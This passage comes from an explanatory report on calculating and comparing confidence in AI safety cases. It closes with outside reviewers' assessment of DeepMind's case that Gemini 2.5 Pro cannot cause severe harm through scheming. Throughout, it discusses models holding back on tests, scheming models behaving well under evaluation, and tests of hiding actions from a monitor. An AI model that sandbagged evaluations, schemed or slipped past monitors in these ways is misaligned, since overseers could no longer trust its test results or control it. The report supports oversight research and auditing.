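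Every additional claim that carries any doubt lowers the total, so a developer who writes down twenty conditions gets a worse figure than one who writes down five and leaves the other fifteen in K. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both formulas but now reserve them for special cases, partly because the results fall so fast and barely reflect the argument's structure. Assurance 2.0 also lets assessors adjust a result by hand, for instance to raise the figure for an argument with smaller, better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments make assessments harder to reproduce and compare. If an assessor doesn't record an adjustment, it becomes another hidden condition.

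### Detection, revision and removal

Barrett and colleagues examined the part of the case claiming that the company will detect a new kind of cyberattack and take the AI system offline within seven days. For this to happen, monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within five days of detection, and the company must remove the system within one day of the top-level claim becoming false. With purely illustrative inputs, confidence in these three subclaims is 48%, 81% and 56%, respectively.

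The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0. The product gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218.

Barrett and colleagues, who also included a sideclaim that no time is lost between the steps, reported 0 and 0.2. A board might reasonably wonder which of these figures to believe.

Bloomfield and Rushby returned to the example ten months later and concluded that the product is exact. By the rules of probability, the chance that detection, revision and removal all succeed is

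P(detection) × P(revision | detection) × P(removal | detection and revision).

This is the conditional chain, which doesn't require the steps to be independent. The five days for revision start only when somebody has detected an attack, and removal follows the earlier steps. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore read the 81% and 56% as conditional on the steps before them, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of the three figures.

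The formula is right, but the wording of the subclaims specifies only when the time period for each step starts, not what the assessor assumed about the company. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget, people and research may serve all three functions. Effective monitoring would then be a sign of a capable and well-funded team, and an assessor who assumed monitoring was effective might give the revision step 90% instead of 81%. If the assessor judged each step by itself, the three figures are unconditional, and they imply only that the overall probability is between 0 and 48%. The 81% figure alone doesn't show whether the assessor assumed effective monitoring or judged the revision step by itself.

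### One assumption under two claims

An invented example shows the size of the error when two claims share an assumption. Evaluators run one set of tests on whether a model can find weaknesses in software, and another on whether it can exploit them. It does badly on both. Let A be the assumption that the model did not hold back, with P(A) = 0.9. If A is true, each inability claim ("it can't find weaknesses", "it can't exploit them") has a probability of 0.95. If A is false, each has 0.5. Once A is fixed, the two claims are independent. The overall probability of each is

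0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

Suppose the parent claim is that the model lacks both skills. An assessor who doesn't know about A multiplies 0.905 by 0.905 and gets 0.819. The correct calculation works out each case separately:

0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.837.

The product is slightly too low, because claims that share an assumption tend to be true together.

Now suppose the parent claim is that the model can't carry out an attack from start to finish. An attacker needs both skills, so the claim holds if the model lacks either one. The product of doubts gives 0.095 × 0.095, or 0.9% doubt. The correct figure is

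0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.027,

or 2.7%, three times as much. Nearly all of it comes from the one case in ten in which the model held back, when both tests are misleading at once.

The second error grows quickly as the developer adds tests. With five claims of this kind, any one of which would be enough, the product of doubts is less than 0.001%, but the true doubt is 0.3%, about 400 times greater. If the model did hold back, each further test only halves the remaining doubt, whereas the product of doubts is calculated as if each test cut it to less than a tenth. Ignoring a shared assumption therefore makes an argument look too weak when every claim must hold and too strong when one is enough. Developers who offer several layers of defence are usually arguing that any one layer would be enough.

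The distortion is even worse if the evaluators report 0.95 for each claim and leave out "given that the model did not hold back". Multiplying the two 5% doubts then gives 0.25%, less than a tenth of the true figure. For the claim that the model lacks both skills, multiplying the two reported probabilities gives 0.90, which is now too high.

### Figures from different conditions

Sometimes the figures being combined rest on assumptions that can't all be true. Suppose one team tests a model with its safeguards off and is 90% confident that the model can't find weaknesses. Another team tests it with safeguards on and is 98% confident that users can't get the model to exploit weaknesses. An assessor who wants the probability that both claims are true multiplies the two figures and reports 88%.

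The 88% figure matches the probability in any one situation only by coincidence. Suppose the missing figures are 99% for the claim about finding weaknesses with safeguards on, and 60% for the claim about exploiting them with safeguards off. If the claims are independent within each condition, the probability that both hold is 97% with safeguards and 54% without. For the model behind the company's interface, 88% is cautious, because safeguards can hardly make a model better at finding weaknesses. For a stolen copy without safeguards, it is far too high.

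Both teams may have done careful work, and the mistake appears only when someone combines their results. Barrett and colleagues' checklist for developers includes checking whether separate safety cases, such as those for an AI system and its surrounding infrastructure, make compatible assumptions. An assessor can do the same check within a single case by writing the conditions next to each figure before multiplying the figures.

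### Twelve methods and their failures

Safety engineers had proposed ways to calculate confidence long before anyone wrote a safety case for a language model. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve of them for NASA. Five use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain statement and an arrow shows that the probability of one statement depends on another. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish ignorance from disbelief, and one takes weighted averages.

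Where possible, Graydon and Holloway took the inventors' worked example for each method, kept the weights and formulas, and changed only some of the evidence or how the argument divided the hazards. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. The other three had no suitable example to start from.

One of the nine is a Bayesian network that Xingyu Zhao and three co-authors published in 2012 for the claim "system S is safe". The claim depends mainly on whether engineers have eliminated hazards A and B (90% confidence) and whether the list of hazards is complete (85%). The network gives 89.46% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list is complete. Raising it to 99.9% gives 89.996% confidence in safety, and lowering it to 0.1% gives 86.404%. Someone almost certain that the engineers have missed hazards would therefore still be 86%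 confident that the system is safe.

The reason is a condition buried in the network. All three results fit the formula

0.9 × (1 − 0.04 × P(list incomplete)),

so even a certainly incomplete list removes only 4% of the confidence. In effect, the network sets the probability of safety given an incomplete list at 0.864. Few engineers would defend that number if they saw it written down, but it sits in a table of conditional probabilities that Zhao and his co-authors themselves called "very arbitrary".

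In other counterexamples, the score stays high despite bad evidence because the rest of the evidence is good. In one, the evidence that engineers have eliminated one of a system's 21 hazards is discredited, but the score for the whole argument drops only from 0.801 to 0.765 because the method averages over the hazards. Some results also depend on how the analyst divides up the hazards. With two subclaims at 95% and 50%, a plain average gives 72.5%. If the analyst splits the stronger one into ten, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although the system is no safer.

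Graydon and Holloway found empirical support for only two of the twelve methods, and that support was thin. One team compared its method with the judgments of 31 master's students. The other showed its method to 21 safety experts; 13 agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, and eight were neutral.

### Does the reply succeed?

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that an assessor with 0.1% confidence in the hazard list would reject the argument at the logical check, before calculating anything. Their formula also behaves better without the check, because it multiplies by the sideclaim. Confidence in safety is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, 89.9% when it is 99.9%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%. (They misquote the lowest input as 0.01% and so print 0.009%.)

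This answers the hazard-list example well. It is a less convincing answer to the objection to averaging, because the logical check removes only claims too weak for anyone to accept. Suppose assessors accept 20 hazard claims at 99% and one at 70%. The plain average is 97.6%, but the probability that all 21 are true, if they are independent, is 57%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to draw attention to the weak claim. It will for an assessor who looks at every figure in the diagram, but a board that receives only the 97.6% won't notice the weak claim.

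They call the example of splitting one subclaim into ten contrived, and reply that confidence in each part would be lower than in the whole. That may be true of a test campaign cut into ten shorter ones, since each provides less evidence. But an assessor who is 95% confident that engineers have eliminated all ten hazards must be at least 95% confident about each one. The better defence is their own weighted formula, in which the ten parts share the weight of the original claim and the total stays at 72.5%.

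Graydon and Holloway also asked for evidence on whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar figures, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system produce similar figures, and whether systems with low figures have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby provide no experiments on these points. They recommend the calculation as a supplement to logical review, mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more work is worthwhile. A rough method may be good enough for that. But anyone who wants to compare a developer's 95% with an auditor's 85% needs to know how much two people's figures differ when they apply the method to identical material, and so far nobody has measured this for Assurance 2.0.

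### What a Bayesian network can expose

Despite the Zhao example, a carefully built network can reveal a dependence that simpler formulas hide. Bloomfield and Rushby show this with the software-testing model whose results appeared earlier. Its weak point is the test oracle, meaning whatever is used to judge whether a program's output is right. In an AI evaluation, the oracle might be an answer key or another model that grades the answers.

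In the ordinary argument diagram, "the oracle is correct" is an assumption assigned 92%, with nothing supporting it. Bloomfield and Rushby average that 92% with 97% for the test results and 99% for the specification, and get 96% for the claim that the software is correct. (Averaging is a strange choice because the argument needs all three, and their product is 88%.) A reader who saw only the 96% would have no reason to ask about the oracle.

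The network also includes the fact that programmers and testers work from the same specification, which is correct with probability 0.99. If the specification is correct, the program is correct with probability 0.99 and the oracle with probability 0.95. If it is wrong, these probabilities fall to 0.50 and 0.02. The correctness of the specification is therefore a shared assumption, like A in the invented example.

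Overall, the oracle is correct 94% of the time. But when the program is wrong, the specification is often to blame, and then the oracle is usually wrong too. Among incorrect programs, the oracle is correct only 64% of the time. An incorrect program passes its tests with probability 0.05 under a correct oracle and 0.30 under a bad one. An assessor who ignored the connection would put its chance of passing at

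0.94 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.30 ≈ 0.065.

With the connection included, it is

0.64 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.30 ≈ 0.14,

more than twice as high, and a bad oracle accounts for over three quarters of it.

Bloomfield and Rushby report a 33.07% chance that an incorrect program will pass, but their printed tables give 14%. They suggest that an assessor who can't easily inspect the oracle could check whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to reveal whether it is correct. If the developer tests only programs whose specifications do well on this check, an incorrect program's chance of passing falls to 13% by their reported figures, or to about 8% by the printed tables.

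Software can't produce such a network from the argument diagram, because the diagram doesn't record that two claims have a common source. A person has to think of the connection and draw it. Each missing arrow is an assumption of independence, and a condition that nobody thought of has no node. Building the networks is also laborious. For one method they reviewed, Graydon and Holloway counted twelve nodes, nine input probabilities and a table of conditional probabilities for every reasoning step. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore build networks only for steps whose subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways, and use the simpler formulas elsewhere.

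## Why do developers, regulators and auditors assign different probabilities to the same system?

Even with an agreed formula for combining claims, a developer, an auditor and a regulator can report different probabilities for the same system. The rule for updating a prior shows where the difference can come from, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a confidence of 80% means odds of 4 (0.8 / 0.2). In this form,

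odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Before using the rule, an assessor has to decide what the claim C means, which background conditions K to take for granted, and what to count as evidence E, and then supply a prior and a likelihood ratio. Two assessors can differ on any of these five points. Knowing where they differ is useful because showing a regulator more test results won't help if the regulator and the developer have different claims in mind.

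### Telling the five apart

| Source of difference | What to ask both assessors | Sign that this is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Would the claim be true or false in each of these imagined futures? | They sort the futures differently |
| Background conditions | What would your figure be if this assumption were true? | The figures come together |
| Evidence | What is your figure now that you have read the other's documents? | The figures come together |
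| Prior | What was your figure before the evidence? | They started from different figures |
| Force of the evidence | How probable was this result from a safe system, and from a dangerous one? | Their likelihood ratios differ |

The claim should come first, since the other answers mean little until both assessors are judging the same claim. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some companies describe the risk they will tolerate as marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Suppose criminals use a new model to shut down a hospital's computers, but a rival company's existing model would have worked equally well. A developer considering marginal risk could maintain that its model posed no unacceptable cyber risk, while a regulator considering total harm would call that claim false.

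Assessors can also report different probabilities because they treat background conditions differently. In the earlier example, the claim has a probability of 0.99 if the model did not hold back in its tests and 0.60 if it did. A developer who assumes that the model did not hold back reports 99%, while an auditor who is only 70% sure of this reports 87%. When asked to make the developer's assumption, the auditor also answers 99%, so they disagree only about whether the model held back.

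Assessors can easily test for differences in evidence when they can exchange documents. If confidentiality prevents this, the better-informed assessor can at least share the probability they assigned before reading the confidential material, ideally from a note made at the time.

Assessors can also read the same document and disagree about how much it proves. Suppose a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) reports that it found nothing serious. The developer gives this result a probability of 0.95 if the system is safe and 0.2 if it is dangerous, a likelihood ratio of 4.75. The auditor accepts the 0.95 but puts the second probability at 0.7, which lowers the ratio to about 1.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the auditor some support, warning that finding no risks doesn't imply that the risks are low, because bugs often escape red teams, especially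 teams with limited access or resources. If the auditor would accept 4.75 for a team with full access and plenty of time, the two disagree about a background condition, namely how much access and time this team had. Both should commit to their two probabilities before they see the result, because afterwards they may be tempted to dismiss an unwelcome result as the product of a poor test.

Priors and evidence can be hard to separate. Shafer argued in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* that there is no natural division between old evidence, which goes into the prior, and new evidence, which updates it, so the assessor has to make one. If an auditor's prior is high because they reviewed the developer's previous model, a colleague with a lower prior may simply have seen less evidence.

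When two assessors differ in both the prior and the likelihood ratio, odds show how much each difference contributes. Suppose the developer starts at 90% (odds of 9) and uses a likelihood ratio of 10, which gives odds of 90, or 98.9%. The auditor starts at 50% (odds of 1) and uses a ratio of 3, which gives odds of 3, or 75%. Their final odds differ by a factor of 30, which is a factor of 9 from the priors multiplied by 3.3 from the likelihood ratios. Percentage points are less helpful because each contribution depends on which difference is removed first. Adopting the developer's prior would add 21 points to the auditor's figure, but only 8 if the auditor had already adopted the developer's likelihood ratio.

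### When the prior decides the result

The prior matters most for risks about which tests reveal little. One of these is scheming, in which a model hides goals of its own behind cooperative behaviour. Suppose a company wants the probability that its model is scheming to be at most 0.25%. An optimistic assessor, after reading all the existing research, puts it at 3%. The company then produces new evidence that is 13 times as probable if the model is not scheming as if it is. The odds of scheming fall to

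(0.03 / 0.97) / 13 ≈ 0.0024,

which is a probability of about 0.24%, just inside the limit.

A pessimistic assessor has read the same research, agrees completely about the force of the new evidence, but starts at 30%. For this assessor the odds fall to

(0.30 / 0.70) / 13 ≈ 0.033,

or a probability of about 3.2%. The evidence that satisfied the optimist has only brought the pessimist to roughly where the optimist began. The company would need a second body of evidence, just as strong and independent of the first, and even that would leave the pessimist a hair above the limit, at 0.253%.

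Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13 is hard enough to produce once, because a scheming model would try to behave well in tests. Neither assessor has made an arithmetic mistake, and exchanging documents won't help because they have read the same ones. They could still ask each other where the 3% and the 30% came from, and might find that one of them has a poor reason. If they don't find one, a company can't say whether it has met a limit of 0.25% without saying whose probability it is using.

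### Three passes out of how many?

An outsider also has to ask how the evidence reached them. In an invented example, a safe system passes each test with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.5, and the tests are otherwise independent. The developer names three tests and reports that the system passed them. If it planned and ran only those three, the likelihood ratio is

(0.9 / 0.5)³ = 5.8,

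and an outsider who was 80% confident that the system is safe should now be 96% confident.

But perhaps the developer ran ten tests, picked three that the system passed, and said nothing of the rest. It could have written such a report whenever the system passed at least three. A safe system is practically certain to do that, and a dangerous one does it with probability 0.945. The ratio is therefore only

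1 / 0.945 = 1.06,

and the outsider should move from 80% to 81%.

The same report could even be terrible news. If the outsider knows that there were ten tests, and that this developer always reports every pass, three reported passes mean seven failures. The likelihood ratio is then

(0.9³ × 0.1⁷) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.000075,

and the outsider should be almost certain that the system is dangerous.

The problem comes from choosing which results to report after seeing them, not from leaving out seven of them. If a regulator had randomly picked three of the ten tests before anyone saw the results, and the system had passed all three, the ratio would still be 5.8.

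Usually the outsider doesn't know how the developer chose. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the developer planned only three tests and a 10% chance that it picked three passes out of ten. Then the probability of the report is

0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.756

for a safe system, and

0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.945 = 0.207

for a dangerous one. The ratio falls from 5.8 to 3.7, and if the outsider thinks the two explanations equally likely it falls to 1.6. A little suspicion has a large effect because a dangerous system seldom passes three planned tests, but it nearly always supplies three passes to pick from.

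### Reporting protocols

The outsider lacks a protocol here, a set of rules that fixes in advance what they might learn and under what conditions. Shafer (2021), in *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating*, restates an argument he first made in 1985, that updating on a piece of information is legitimate only if a protocol had identified it as something the assessor might learn.

*One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners* (Neufeld and Finnestad, 2021) retells a puzzle from the 1985 article. A dealer gives a player two cards from a pack containing only the ace and two of hearts and the ace and two of spades. One of the six possible hands has both aces, so the probability of two aces is 1/6. If the dealer asks "do you have an ace?" and the player says yes, the probability rises to 1/5. If the dealer instead asks about the ace of hearts, a yes raises it to 1/3.

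Now suppose the dealer asks only whether the player has an ace, and the player says yes and volunteers that one of the cards is the ace of hearts. The probability that the player holds both aces depends on how the player chooses which ace to name. Assume that a player with only one ace always names it. If a player with both aces picks one at random to name, the probability stays at 1/5. If they always name hearts, it is 1/3, and if they always name spades, it is 0. An auditor who asks whether a model passed a particular test is like a dealer who asks specifically about the ace of hearts, while a developer who volunteers the same pass is more like the player who names the ace without being asked.

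Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, worked out when an assessor can safely ignore how they came to receive a report. They distinguish a "naive" space, which contains only the possible states of the world, from a "sophisticated" space, which also contains what the assessor would hear in each state. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer, and conditioning in the naive space gives the same answer only if the assessor was equally likely to receive the report in every state in which it is true, a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random".

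The hand-picked tests violate it. If the system passed exactly three tests, the developer had to name those three. If it passed all ten, the developer could have named any of 120 sets of three, so the chance of this particular report was 1 in 120. The report is therefore more likely to come from a system that passed few tests, which cancels nearly all of the favorable evidence in it.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold only when no two possible reports can both be true. A complete table of ten results meets this requirement, because two different tables must disagree on at least one result. A reader can therefore take the table at face value if the developer committed in advance to publishing all of it, whatever the results. When reports can both be true, such as "it passed the hacking tests" and "it passed the biology tests", the reader generally needs to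 know why the developer chose one over the other.

It may be impossible to list everything a developer could have disclosed. Grünwald and Halpern admit that people often can't construct the sophisticated space, which includes the possible reports, and may not realise they need it until they have heard the report. Shafer considers it "deceptive" to leave the protocol (the rule for what gets disclosed) unstated, because trying to state it would make obvious how often nobody can. His earlier response on belief functions was more lenient. He allowed that conditioning without a protocol can be persuasive if the choice of information is not systematically biased, but warned that it may leave people open to manipulation by those who supply the information. This more lenient view is hard to apply to a company reporting on its own product.

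*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for cases in which nobody knows how the information was selected. Grünwald and Halpern mention a cruder option, ignoring the information, and report that it works better than naive conditioning in many situations. It would work better for the hand-picked tests, because ignoring the report amounts to using a ratio of 1, which is much closer to the correct 1.06 than 5.8 is. But an outsider who ignored every developer report would also stay at 80% when three planned passes justified 96%.

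### What each party knows

The developer knows which tests it ran and abandoned, how hard its staff tried to draw out the model's abilities, and what it has built but not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. A regulator may even need facts such as the amount of computing power used in training to show that the law covers a system, but be unable to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

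Outside auditors typically see more than the public and much less than the staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that most auditors have tested models through an external interface, which gives them little idea of how a model interacts with the company's own systems. But auditors can learn things that the developer doesn't know. In March 2026 an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Auditors who work with several developers can also compare the developers' methods, though they may have promised not to tell one client about another.

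Regulators may know about accidents at other companies. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours. Governments may also have intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse AI models. Suppose a safety case assumes that attackers will be amateurs, but the regulator has learned that a well-funded criminal group is interested in the model. The regulator will give the system a lower probability of being safe, and if it can't reveal why, the developer will think the regulator is being too cautious.

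Even assessors within a single company can have different information. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, which would be mostly unnecessary if managers always knew what their engineers knew.

### What silence is worth

Developers control much of the evidence that outsiders see, and they usually want a favourable assessment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to reveal stress tests that point to weak safeguards. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. Users found that it occasionally became deceptive or aggressive, but Microsoft never published a report on the incident. Anyone later estimating how often such products go wrong had to do so without Microsoft's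 analysis.

Economists have argued that hiding bad results shouldn't work. Suppose four developers know that their systems fail 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of the time, and can prove it. Customers at first assume that a silent developer's system has the average failure rate, 2.5%. The developers at 1% and 2% therefore publish their results. The average for the silent ones is now 3.5%, so the developer at 3% publishes too, and customers can guess that the remaining system fails 4% of the time.

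*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets for AI systems, calls this "unraveling" argument classic but questions whether it describes real markets. Sellers can publish only their best results, delay or bury the bad ones, or make the information too complicated to follow. The paper concludes that hiding information is profitable unless enforceable rules exist that sellers can't game. The unraveling argument also requires customers to know that there is something to disclose. In the example of the ten tests, an outsider who has never heard of the other seven can't infer anything from their omission.

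Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that precise details of a company's safeguards could help attackers get around them. Withholding should lower an outsider's confidence that a system is safe only if the developer would be more likely to withhold information about a dangerous system than about a safe one. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the likelihood ratio of safe to dangerous is 0.5, and the outsider's confidence should fall from 80% to 67%. If a security policy makes both probabilities 0.8, withholding is not evidence either way. A developer with real secrets to protect therefore benefits from deciding what to withhold before it has any results.

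Charnock and colleagues propose a related rule for reports by outside evaluators who work inside a company. The developer could redact sensitive details, but the evaluator would keep editorial control, so nobody could remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.

### Reasonable differences and suspicious ones

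Honest assessors will often disagree, because they have different experience and the rules of probability don't determine whether to start at 3% or 30%. Some writers are also not very worried about the developer's incentives. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns the documents that developers publish alongside downloadable models, accepts that developers want their systems to look good. It treats this as a general difficulty with disclosure, and expects selective reporting to become harder when a developer's documentation has to agree with its usage policies and licences. Independent audits would help too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* adds that developers benefit from identifying worrying uses of their systems, because they can then address them before a serious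 incident occurs. On this view, a high figure from a developer may well be the honest judgment of the people who know the system best.

A sceptic would answer that developers also have the most to gain from releasing the system, and that their bias need not involve dishonesty. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that researchers' biases influence which problems they study, and therefore what evidence exists. A developer could publish everything it found and still have looked mainly where it expected favourable results.

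A single pair of figures can't show whether inside information explains why a developer is more confident than an auditor, but a long series might. Inside information can lower confidence as well as raise it. Suppose the auditor is at 80%, and the developer has one additional test result that could put its own confidence at either 95% or 65%, with equal probability. The average is still 80%. If both assessors share a prior and agree about the strength of the evidence, no extra information of any kind should make the better-informed one more confident on average. A developer whose figure was above the auditor's for twenty systems in a row could not easily attribute this to inside information alone.

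A developer could innocently arrive at consistently lower risk estimates than an auditor by shelving every system with worrying internal results and submitting only the rest. Its private information about the submitted systems would then always be favourable. But an auditor who knows about this policy can treat submission itself as evidence of safety, which should narrow the gap between their estimates. If the gap doesn't narrow, the developer may have a more optimistic prior. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developer sincerely holds a prior that always favours its commercial interests. A record of how often its past claims were wrong would help, at least for failures common enough to count.

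Auditors and regulators also have incentives. An auditor paid by the developer may hope to be hired again, and a regulator is more likely to be blamed for approving a dangerous system than for delaying a safe one. A regulator who believes a claim with 95% confidence might be tempted to report 80% to be careful. The 80% figure would then combine a judgment about the system with a judgment about how much risk to accept, so nobody could compare it with the developer's figure. A regulator who thinks 95% isn't enough should still report 95% and set the requirement at 99%.

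## What did outside reviewers have to assume about Google DeepMind's published safety case?

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and eight colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The paper contains a set of tests and a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming. A year later, six outside reviewers tried to assess the case using little more than public documents, and had to supply several of its background conditions themselves.

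### The argument and the tests

The top-level claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", that is, even if it pursued objectives its developer didn't intend. One branch of the argument is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth (acting against its developer without getting caught) at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness (knowing and using facts about its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it). The other branch is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

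DeepMind's researchers support the first branch mostly with reasoning. They cite two earlier works for the claim that situational awareness is necessary. They also argue that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as those employees.

For the second branch, the researchers ran five tests of stealth and compared the model with a small number of people. In one test, the model has to do something subversive and then remove the traces. In another, it has to word forbidden content so that an automated monitor misses it, and in a third it tries to sway a person's decision unnoticed. Eleven more tests measure situational awareness, mostly by checking whether the model notices that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The researchers concluded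 that the model did worse than humans on stealth and failed the situational-awareness tests. The Future of Life Institute's independent summary, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), counts only seven situational-awareness tests, so the researchers probably added some in a later version of the paper.

DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that an AI may act faster than its overseers, have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee, or write code that no reviewer understands. They also acknowledged that the company might oversee the AI less strictly than it oversees its staff to save money, that the tests might be too specific, and that the model could have held back during them. They still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate how likely any of these weaknesses was to undermine it.

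### What the reviewers supplied

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the outside assessment, which Stephen Barrett led. The team members each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Their only contact with DeepMind was some clarification of the top-level claim beforehand and a chance for the company to comment on a draft. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract the developer's bias towards its own case. DeepMind's researchers had already raised ten of the 20 defeaters the team listed.

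The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research. Each reviewer listed its possible purposes, and the combined list has 14 entries, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. They then applied the standards for a deployment decision. This choice affects how much doubt is tolerable, though not how probable the claim is. If they had read the case as research, they would have treated most of the missing documents as suggestions for future work.

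The paper also left "severe harm" undefined, giving examples such as cyberoffense but no threshold. Another DeepMind paper, from April 2025, describes severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity and leaves the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident, closely following a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. By their account, New York's RAISE Act sets a lower threshold for casualties, at more than 50 people killed or severely injured. An accident that killed 60 people would therefore count as severe under the New York definition but not under theirs.

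The choice of threshold also affects whether the reviewers' counterexamples count as severe harm. They cite two accidents to show that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million when faulty code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike accident exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. If severe harm has to be harm to humanity as a whole, it is debatable whether either accident qualifies.

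The next problem was what counts as the system. "AI model X" could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory, permissions, monitors and human supervisors. The reviewers outlined a system with eleven components and argued that DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model. This is a bit harsh, since the situational-awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux machine. But a deployed agent may also have memory that lasts between sessions, and its prompts may reveal how the company works. It could then learn about its situation gradually, or hide an attack in a series of steps that each look innocent. The model's low scores are therefore fairly good evidence about the model as tested, but weaker evidence about an agent with these additions.

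DeepMind's researchers limited the case to "internal deployment" without explaining who would use the model or for what. The term could mean a few research teams, all of DeepMind, or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers inferred that DeepMind staff might use the model for AI research and safety work, but they left open how much further its use would extend and judged exposure to be substantial either way. That judgment seems right if the model can change code that reaches billions of phones. If only a small team used the model, on computers isolated from Google's products, many of the routes to harm that the reviewers considered would disappear, including one in which a coding agent's mistake takes down Google's cloud services.

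The argument also depends on oversight, which the paper describes only in general terms. The reviewers found nothing about who approves the model's actions, how quickly anyone can intervene, or how to shut the model down. The argument diagram labels the claim that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They sketched the roles and controls that a deployment would normally have, and treated the effectiveness of oversight as uncertain. If DeepMind watches its AI agents at least as closely as its employees, top human-level stealth may be a sensible threshold. But if engineers approve AI-written code without proper review because there is too much to read, a much less stealthy model could do damage, and showing that Gemini is less stealthy than the best humans wouldn't establish that it is safe.

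Finally, the reviewers wanted to know how long the case would remain valid. The paper extends it to the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but sets no measurable condition for ending it sooner. The reviewers proposed no period of their own, but recommended that a developer reassess its case after events such as a model update, a jump in capability or a change in how the company uses the model. Unlike a claim about the tested version on the day of the test, a claim that covers its successors needs an assumption about progress. DeepMind was presumably working to improve planning and awareness of context during those four months because customers want these abilities, which could also undermine the case.

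### "Almost certainly incapable" and "could not"

In the abstract, DeepMind's researchers describe the model as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm, but their argument diagram says it "could not" do so. These are compatible if "could not cause severe harm" is the claim and "almost certainly" is the researchers' confidence in it. But the diagram omits their confidence, so a board that sees only the diagram might think there is no doubt. "Almost certainly" is also vague. A reader who takes it to mean 95% has fifty times as much doubt as one who takes it to mean 99.9%.

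The text and the diagram also differ in scope. The text is mostly about severe harm "via scheming", but the claim in the diagram leaves out those words. After their exchange with DeepMind, the reviewers understood the omission to be deliberate, on the reasoning that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The broader claim is much harder to support because it must also rule out severe harm that doesn't involve scheming. One of the works the paper cites on situational awareness also discusses failures that don't require it, such as a model that learned the wrong goal in training. An employee could also mistakenly give an agent excessive permissions, and the agent could then cause a serious outage without hiding anything.

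An assessor who reads only the diagram could therefore report a different probability from one who reads only the abstract, even though both believe they are assessing DeepMind's conclusion. The reviewers recommended either adding the scheming restriction to the claim, which would take only a few words, or extending the argument to cover other kinds of harm.

### Supposing that the model is misaligned

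The phrase "even if it was misaligned" makes the case more cautious, because the developer doesn't have to prove that the model has good intentions, which nobody knows how to do reliably. But an assessor who supposes that the model is misaligned must also suppose that it may have had a reason to do badly on the tests, which changes what the assessor can conclude from them.

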